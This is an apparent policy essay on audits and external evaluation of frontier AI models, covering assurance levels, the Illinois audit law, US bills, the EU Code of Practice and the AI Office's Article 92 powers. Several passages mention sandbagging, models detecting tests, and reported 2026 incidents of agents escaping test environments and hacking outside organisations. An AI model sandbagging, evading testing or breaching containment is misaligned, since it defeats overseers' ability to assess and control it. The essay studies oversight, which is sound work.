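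At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the system they examine is the one customers use, and compare release checklists and decision records with what staff tell them. These checks can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The auditors still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

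**AAL-3** is for cases where that assumption is too generous. Auditors monitor the company continuously and keep accounts of how it uses its computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap. They can detect most concealment and corner-cutting, but could still be fooled if someone compromised the monitoring or several parties colluded.

At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams work separately, inspect hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even this level does not guarantee protection against entirely new methods of evasion or hardware compromised before it reached the company.

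For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given enough investment. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though research might make them possible during 2027.

On paper, AAL-1, the recommended minimum, is weaker than a DSA audit. The DSA requires reasonable assurance, while AAL-1 is labelled limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. In practice, an AAL-1 report might be more informative than some DSA reports, because the auditors would test the model directly and state plainly what they had taken on trust. EY's audit of YouTube, for example, had to meet the reasonable assurance standard, but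 EY gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms.

If competition tempts companies to cut corners, the most important audits are those that can detect concealment, which start at AAL-3. A law passed today could realistically require only AAL-1 or AAL-2, where auditors depend on the company's good faith. This weakens the case for compulsion somewhat, but mandatory audits at these levels can still help, because a company that is reluctant to volunteer for an audit may be unwilling to lie during one, and a law can make lying to the auditor an offence. These audits are still unlikely to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

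### Third-party assessment by default

In a March 2025 statement for interface, a European think tank, Soder and Oueslati called for the EU's Code of Practice, then being drafted, to require an outside assessment before any release. The assessment would include an independent review of the provider's risk management and a series of tests meant to elicit harmful output. Under their proposal, a provider could get an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor.

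This is a good answer to the objection that there are too few assessors for a mandate. Many providers would qualify for the exemption while assessors are scarce, and it would gradually stop applying as the market grows, without any change to the rules. However, a provider could avoid assessment by searching half-heartedly or offering terms that no serious organisation would accept. Soder and Oueslati also want the AI Office to accredit assessors. They propose this to guarantee quality, but a public list of accredited organisations would also make it harder for a provider to claim that nobody was available.

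Proponents of mandatory audits argue that testing by the provider's own staff is not enough. AI testers have wide discretion over their methods, which gives the company many ways to bias the result. EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as medical devices and machinery, and proponents ask why AI models should be exempt if syringes and boilers are not. They also argue that audits would help small businesses. A car manufacturer is usually powerful enough to demand safety certificates from its suppliers, but a small European company that builds on a large AI model has to accept whatever terms it is offered. An independent assessment would give thousands of such companies information that none could obtain alone.

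Soder and Oueslati consider the DSA a particularly powerful precedent because the EU mandated audits under it despite sensitive technology, few experienced assessors and an industry of very large firms. They don't discuss how the first audits, published a few months before their paper, turned out. The precedent therefore shows that the EU can impose such a duty under these conditions, but not that the duty works.

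The final Code resembles their proposal, but because companies can choose not to sign it, it does little about uneven participation.

### Illinois: the first law

Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). There are no Illinois audits to assess yet, so the mandate can be judged only by the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

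**Who must be audited.** The duty applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Even at the high end of the estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost a company just over the revenue threshold about 0.12% of its revenue.

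Each year, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so it falls outside the stated scope of the audit.

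Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues would include.

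The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be demonstrably competent and have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. It is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the company can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read everything on the company's premises.

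The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

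### Which DSA weaknesses Illinois repeats

The Illinois law repeats the most serious weakness of the platform audits, because the company largely writes the standard for its own audit. One developer might promise not to release a model that completes more than a fifth of a set of bioweapon tasks until its safeguards block 99% of attempts, while another promises to "consider additional safeguards" if tests raise concerns. An auditor could easily catch the first developer breaking its promise, but the second promise is almost impossible to break. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, the law may even encourage vague promises. The Act requires a framework to cover the ten subjects but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, and it doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

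In some respects the Act is weaker than the DSA:

- The European Commission receives full audit reports, while Illinois regulators are entitled only to redacted ones. Another section of the Act exempts unredacted reports in the regulators' possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought they might obtain some, but the audit provisions don't require the company to hand one over.
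- An AI developer in Illinois does not have to respond to its auditor's recommendations, as a platform does.
- Illinois has no counterpart to the DSA's limits on selling other services to the audited company or on how long an auditor may keep the same client. The ban on financial interests might cover a large consulting contract, but the Act does not define the term.
- The auditor's right of access is to "materials", with no mention of staff or testing environments as in the DSA rules, so a company could argue that it does not include the model itself.

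The Act avoids some of the DSA's problems. Its list of harms is short and concrete compared with the DSA's broad categories. Its standard of "substantial" compliance allows proportionate judgments, unlike the DSA's all-or-nothing overall opinion. Developers' frameworks are also public before the audit begins, so anyone can criticise a vague one. Facebook's lenient rule for repeat offenders, by contrast, came to light only through its audit report.

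It is harder to predict whether auditors will decline to give an opinion when a regulator is already investigating, as they did on the risk duties of Facebook and TikTok. The Act does not explicitly provide for a disclaimer of opinion, but an auditor could have the same worries about contradicting the attorney general.

An Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any of the four assurance levels. It covers the company's governance, as AAL-2 does, but doesn't guarantee the hands-on testing that even AAL-1 includes. It could still be useful, because a company that quietly skipped a test it had promised to run before a launch would risk a named auditor reporting it publicly.

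### Bills in New York and Congress

New York legislators removed third-party review of safety plans from the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, before passing it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* attributes the change to concerns about cost and effectiveness. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would bring back outside review in a different form. As in Illinois, a verifier would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework, but it would also report where the framework is too vague to assess, whether the company's redactions are lawful, and whether its public statements conflict with the findings. The verifier would publish the summary itself, and regulators could inspect the full report. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do these reviews. These provisions would fix several gaps in the Illinois law, but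 FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to a committee on 15 May 2026.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, developing one part of a broader draft from June. It has two tiers, based on developers' revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with a clearer right of access to staff and systems. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Department of Commerce.

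These verifiers would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, not just whether it had kept its promises. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of Fathom's staff, compares this to a crash test. To get a licence, a verifier would need the department to approve its benchmarks and methods, so the company would no longer set the standard it is judged by. The verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to warn the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, favours this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets methods change with the technology.

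That flexibility leaves the legal test very open. Safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is at least as hard to audit as the DSA's "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might attract more organisations to the work, but it gives them one less reason to be careful. The main remaining sanction would be the loss of the licence. The department must revoke it if a verified model turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

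In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of those bills had reached the House floor. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, so it could end the Illinois experiment early if Congress passes it.

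## The case for external evaluation without a general mandate

Some people who support external testing of frontier models oppose a general legal mandate for it. They would use external evaluators when a model is new or risky enough for the results to affect a decision, and leave other evaluations to the provider's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes much the same approach. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

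The Forum lists three uses for external evaluators. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking that the tests measure the right thing. They can probe the model with their own methods, including attempts to get past its safeguards. They can supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects. The Forum thinks a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need independent tests. An annual audit would instead take place on a fixed schedule.

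### Arguments against a general mandate

The science of evaluating AI models is young. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure skill at puzzles. Small changes to a prompt's wording can shift scores, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. These tests have no technical standards, so evaluators design them differently and their results are hard to compare. If a law required outside testing now, a company could pass a poor test and present the result as official proof of safety.

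But all of these faults affect internal tests too. The Forum itself reports that when outsiders rerun a developer's tests, they often find errors in how the developer ran them. The immaturity of the science is therefore a good reason not to write particular methods into law, but a weaker reason to forgo external evaluation.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a mandate could leave too few for each model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the safety part of the Code of Practice, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the AI Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If providers released 100 such models a year and each needed four specialist teams for four weeks, testing would take 1,600 team-weeks, or about 35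 teams working 46 weeks a year. If only 20 of the models were more dangerous than their predecessors, testing just those would take about seven teams. Supporters of a mandate expect demand to create more evaluators, but training specialists in fields like biological weapons will probably take longer than passing a law.

Deep access to a model creates security risks, which are a good reason to control how outside evaluators work but don't justify keeping them out. Evaluators may want a version without safeguards, or access to the model's weights and internal calculations, to find out the worst it can do. Every extra person with that access is another possible route for theft, and nobody can recall stolen weights. But evaluators don't need their own copy, because they can work through a remote connection, at the provider's offices or on hardware the provider supplies. The provider can also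 run background checks on them.

**Models can change too fast for annual audits.** When releases come every few months, an annual audit may examine a model that most customers have stopped using. The Code instead requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and another before releasing a change that undermines their earlier case for its safety. The timing objection is strong against annual tests of a model's capabilities but much weaker against an audit like the one in Illinois, because a company's procedures for approving releases usually outlast any single model.

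**A mandate could turn weak methods into checklists.** For example, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) suggested a target for the engineering hours a company spends drawing out a model's most dangerous capabilities. For the highest risks, it was 75% of the hours spent on the same kind of work in the company's largest non-safety project. Because the target counted hours, a company could meet it by testing slowly by hand, then miss it after automating the same tests. The final Code has no such target.

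The platform audits partly support this argument, since auditors often accepted a documented process as enough although the rules required them to judge effectiveness. A mandate for AI models could therefore produce checklists even if its drafters wanted real tests. However, voluntary testing can also become a formality, especially if the company chooses the tests.

### What the Code of Practice requires

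The Code takes a middle course, with a rule that binds only signatories and has two exemptions. The rule is in Appendix 3.5, and Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators should get. In practice, a signatory goes through these steps before releasing a model:

1. It lists the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.
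2. For each risk, it decides whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If so, it needs no external evaluation for that risk.
3. For the remaining risks, it looks for independent evaluators with expertise in the subject, experience of testing models and good information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it.
4. It gives them the access, information, time and other resources they need. It may not store or analyse the questions they put to the model, or the answers, without their permission.
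5. It adds the results to those of its own tests, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and reports to the AI Office.

Evaluators' access can go far beyond what a customer gets. Where appropriate, it includes the model's written reasoning, the raw scores behind each word it produces, and data on its internal calculations. It also includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If the public version refuses to discuss explosives, an evaluator who tests only that version learns little about how much the model knows about them and may underestimate the danger.

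Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data, earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering help. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That includes designing the tests and analysing the results, which is fairly tight for anyone starting from scratch. The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the provider wide discretion over how much access to grant.

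The first exemption depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". The provider must know the reference model in detail, which in practice usually means that it made the model itself. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
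- There is no other known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially raise the risk.

The second exemption applies if the provider searches early for outside evaluators, promptly notifies any it has identified, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that qualifies for the exemption can release the model without an outside evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

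After release, signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This gives outsiders a chance to catch dangers the first evaluators missed, but similarly safe models are exempt from this duty too.

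### Three models from one provider

Suppose a company that has signed the safety chapter releases three models within a year. The scores are invented, and higher means more capable.

| | Model A: first flagship | Model B: smaller and cheaper | Model C: built for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Biology | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Hacking | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| **External evaluation needed?** | | | |
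| CBRN weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Probably |
| Manipulation | Yes, but no evaluator found | No | No |

Model A is far more capable than anything the company has made before, so it has no reference model and needs outside evaluation for all four risks. The company finds evaluators for three of them. No qualified evaluator answers its public call to test the fourth, manipulation, so the company relies on its own tests for that risk and allows a wider margin for error. It decides that all the risks are acceptable, sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model. Model A can now serve as a reference model.

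Model B scores slightly lower than Model A on everything and has the same safeguards, so the company can release it without any outside evaluation. That seems sensible for biology and hacking, where outside evaluators have already tested the stronger model. It is harder to defend for manipulation, because no outsider has tested either model for it. The Code still allows it, because it requires a reference model to have gone through the company's full risk assessment but doesn't require an external evaluation.

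Model C is much better at hacking, so it needs a new external evaluation for cyberattacks. It probably needs one for loss of control too, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may also be better at escaping its own restrictions. If Model C were a new flagship with a general score of 85, it would fail the comparison for all four risks. The exemption therefore mostly benefits smaller models, specialised models and minor updates, which is roughly what supporters of selective testing want.

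### How the rule changed during drafting

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The first draft had the broadest rule, calling for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk, by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that this went beyond the AI Act, which treats internal and external testing as alternatives, and that the draft did not specify who was capable of testing the most complex models. The article also noted that the Commission could make the Code, including the testing rule, legally binding across the EU. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that power.

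The second draft was much narrower. It required outside assessment of a risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that looked for an assessor in good faith and found none could use its own staff. The drafters explained that providers had called the field too young for strict mandates and feared that outside assessment would become a form of official pre-approval. Other participants had asked for stricter rules than those in the first draft. The drafters added that providers could reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded their disagreement.

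The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that industry bodies singled out its "burdensome" external risk assessments. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, complained instead in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the role of external evaluations was still unclear. Küsters also warned that, under the influence of large US companies, the Code might merely legitimise what those companies already did.

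The final text of July 2025 is stricter than the second draft in one important respect. Under the second draft, a provider could argue that its model was no more dangerous than a rival's, but the final text allows that comparison only with a model the provider knows in detail. The final text is also more concrete about the search for an evaluator, and it suggests 20 business days, which matches the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed.

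In other respects, the final rule is weaker than the second draft, which covered "relevant parts" of the whole risk assessment and encouraged outside reviews of a company's safety framework. Appendix 3.5 covers only tests of the model, so outsiders can find that a model is dangerous without examining how the company decides what to do about it.

### What providers asked for

Three papers in the German parliament's lobby register show in more detail what companies wanted. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent two of them to the economics ministry in February and April 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Google's German subsidiary sent the third to members of parliament in February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*,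 2025).

Microsoft's first paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving outsiders "non-restrictive" access to released models, along with time, engineering help and computing power. Companies at the time gave access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules. Microsoft wanted the Code to accept other forms of outside scrutiny, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. These methods are cheap and can draw on far more people than a formal evaluation. But participants usually see only the public version of a model, so these methods are a poor substitute for testing a model without its safeguards.

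In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for external assessment to be optional. It argued that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that there are few expert assessors, and that there is no settled way to tell whether an external test is valid. Microsoft therefore argued that compulsory assessments would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. It also objected to specifying qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD, before there was evidence that they mattered.

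Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would merely encourage an outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and the provider could find a qualified assessor. A company with a large safety team could nearly always say it had enough expertise, so the Code would rarely encourage outside assessment of the most powerful models. The proposal treats evaluators as a way to fill gaps in a company's expertise and doesn't address the possibility that a company has excellent experts and a commercial reason to play down what they find.

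Google's one-page paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, criticised compulsory third-party risk assessments "at every development step" (in translation) as bureaucratic and contrary to the Act's risk-based approach. This exaggerated the requirements in the Code's second draft, which was current at the time. That draft called for outside assessment of only some risks before release, plus more exploratory testing afterwards.

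Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded after an investigation that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting. The companies had mixed success on external evaluation. The drafters added exemptions after providers complained, and a PhD is now only one of several suggested qualifications. But the drafters did not make outside testing optional for signatories. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, called the use of external evaluators a controversial provision of the final text.

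Google signed the AI code of practice but warned that steps that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Stieffatre also reports in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice* that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on external evaluators.

### Who checks the exemptions

Critics of this approach can reply that the provider decides whether its own model is exempt, since it chooses the reference model, runs the quick tests and judges whether an increase is "minor". If the science of evaluation is too young to support a mandate, it may also be too young to show that two models are equally safe. Supporters of selective testing rarely address this problem, although their position depends on telling which models need closer testing.

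Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new version scores 3% higher than the one before, and the provider treats each increase as minor and uses the previous version as the reference. After eight releases, the model scores about 27% higher than the last one outsiders tested. The provider would break the rules if it could foresee a material increase in risk at any step, but each step might look harmless. The first reference model can also be one that no outsider ever evaluated, if it was released before the Code came out in July 2025.

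Providers have a strong incentive to use the exemption. If a model is similarly safe for every risk, its provider can skip external evaluation before release and the regular six-month update to the AI Office. The provider also doesn't have to give outsiders special access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model.

A provider could abuse the second exemption by offering evaluators poor terms, because the Code sets no minimum fee and leaves most of the contract to the parties. Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office and EU governments to build up the supply of evaluators through grants and competitions.

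The main check on both exemptions is the report the provider sends to the AI Office. In it, the provider must justify its choice of reference model and explain how the new model meets each condition. If no external evaluator took part, the provider must also state which exemption applied and why. The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. It also gets at least five random examples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and can ask for more.

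This check usually comes too late to stop a release. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, and the AI Office does not have to approve it first. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim report must state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not justify doing without them. The AI Office might therefore not learn why nobody outside the company had tested a model until three weeks after the public started using it.

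Even then, the AI Office had little power over signatories in the Code's first year. Gil Gasiola quotes the Office's promise to treat companies that had not yet fully met their commitments as acting in good faith. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the Act, and it can ask for access to a model whose provider has claimed an exemption. To use that power well, it has to spot doubtful claims in the provider's own account, usually without an outside evaluation to compare them with.

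## The case for evaluation by the regulator itself

A public authority could test the most capable AI models itself, using its own staff and experts it appoints. Unlike a DSA auditor, a regulator doesn't risk losing a client. It can also compel a company to give it access, and it can issue a legal order after a bad result. A private evaluator can usually do little more than publish its findings, and only if its contract allows that.

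The platform record offers some support for this view. The Commission has reached final or preliminary findings against all four services whose first-round auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk. A regulator also has the authority to interpret the law. Auditors avoided deciding what counts as a "critical impact" on risk, but the Commission has to decide such questions when it enforces the rules, and a company that disagrees can challenge the decision in court.

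The same record shows how slow a regulator can be. The Commission began investigating X's transparency in 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. At that pace, a regulator might reach a finding about an AI model only after most customers had moved on to its successors. But testing one model should take far less time than a full investigation.

### What Article 92 allows

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a power of this kind. According to the text of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

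- **Compliance.** The Office wants to know whether the provider is meeting its duties, and the information it obtained through a formal request under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk.** The Office wants to investigate risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. It can send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can investigate "in particular" after such an alert, which suggests that it can also act without one.

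The compliance ground allows the Office to test a model only when the provider's documentation is insufficient. On the risk ground, the Office could test a model even if its provider had answered every question fully. This matters because a model can be dangerous even when its documentation is excellent.

The invented company in the previous section released its Model A without any outside test for manipulation. Suppose that researchers later publish evidence that Model A is unusually good at changing how people vote. An evaluation might then go as follows:

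1. The scientific panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert, or the Office decides to act on its own.
2. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. It can skip this step.
3. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The Board has no veto.
4. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It has to state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.
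5. Commission staff or appointed experts test the model.
6. If the results are bad, the Commission can ask the company to fix the problem or start proceedings that may lead to a fine.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty in the Illinois law.

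### What the July 2026 rules add

The AI Act describes the regulator's access only briefly, mentioning source code, APIs (the interfaces through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) and other "appropriate technical means". A provider could have spent months disputing what that covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, settles much of this.

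Access may now include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it. It may match any access that the provider's own employees have, and go further if the evaluation needs it. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider cannot formally comply while offering a connection too slow for serious testing. To protect the provider, the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the decision has to specify what the Commission wants.

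On paper, this is far more access than most private evaluators get. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains why this access matters. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR described the evaluation as "not robust to sandbagging", which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Uuk argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Testers with the weights could also study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and see what it can do.

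Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test a version without safeguards. The final text does not mention one, although the voluntary Code does. Employee-level access probably covers it, since a provider's own safety staff normally work with such versions.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If testers kept asking about one route to making a toxin, a provider that saw those questions could train the model to refuse them but not similar ones. The Code's protection is weaker because it relies on the provider's promise not to look at what testers do.

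However, switching off logs weakens security. Logs help a company notice when somebody copies its weights, and a provider could reasonably object to giving outsiders its most valuable files with no record of what they did. The regulation's main safeguard is that the Commission must check the experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Switching off logs also doesn't help if the model itself can detect that it is being tested.

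When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's independence, including whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

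Other EU agencies are stricter about conflicts of interest. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency checks for employment in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare five years of interests. The March 2026 draft that Uuk was commenting on did not require declarations, but the final regulation does. It also lets the Commission end an appointment if new circumstances put an expert's independence in serious doubt. It does not include Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on working for a provider afterwards, so an expert who hopes for a job at an AI company still has a reason to evaluate that company leniently.

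The provider has no say in which expert is chosen, but it can object that the expert fails the criteria. An objection can end the appointment only if the provider proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", so objecting should be a poor way to delay an evaluation.

The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It may also keep a standing list of experts and pick from it without another selection procedure, which could save months when millions of people already use the model.

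**Interim measures.** The Commission can order urgent measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This partly answers the complaint that the Code lets a provider submit its report on the day of release, but the Office would still have to learn of the danger before release. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to order such measures after proceedings begin as well, but the final text does not provide for that.

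### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office began by sending model providers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

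The requests cover external evaluation as well as security and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, attributes this to a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. The Office may therefore already have what it needs to question a doubtful claim to one of the Code's exemptions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn the most attention. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

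The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel has existed only since June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, when members were still working out what to do first on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

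Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies.

No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. The spokesperson's statement makes it very unlikely that one has taken place at OpenAI or Anthropic so far, but it does not cover other providers. Four months is also a short time. The questions raised by the summer's incidents are mostly about how the companies contained their agents, which logs and interviews would probably answer better than a new test of the model.

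The incidents have exposed a possible gap in the Office's powers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies' lawyers successfully argue that the Act does not cover such models, the Office could struggle to use Article 92 on an unreleased model, however dangerous it is.

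The Office's capacity is hard to judge from outside. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure included lawyers, economists and policy officers. That year the Commission also put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender, much of it to help evaluate the kinds of risk the Code covers. That would buy a fair amount of testing, but Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their third assurance level to cost several million dollars a year.

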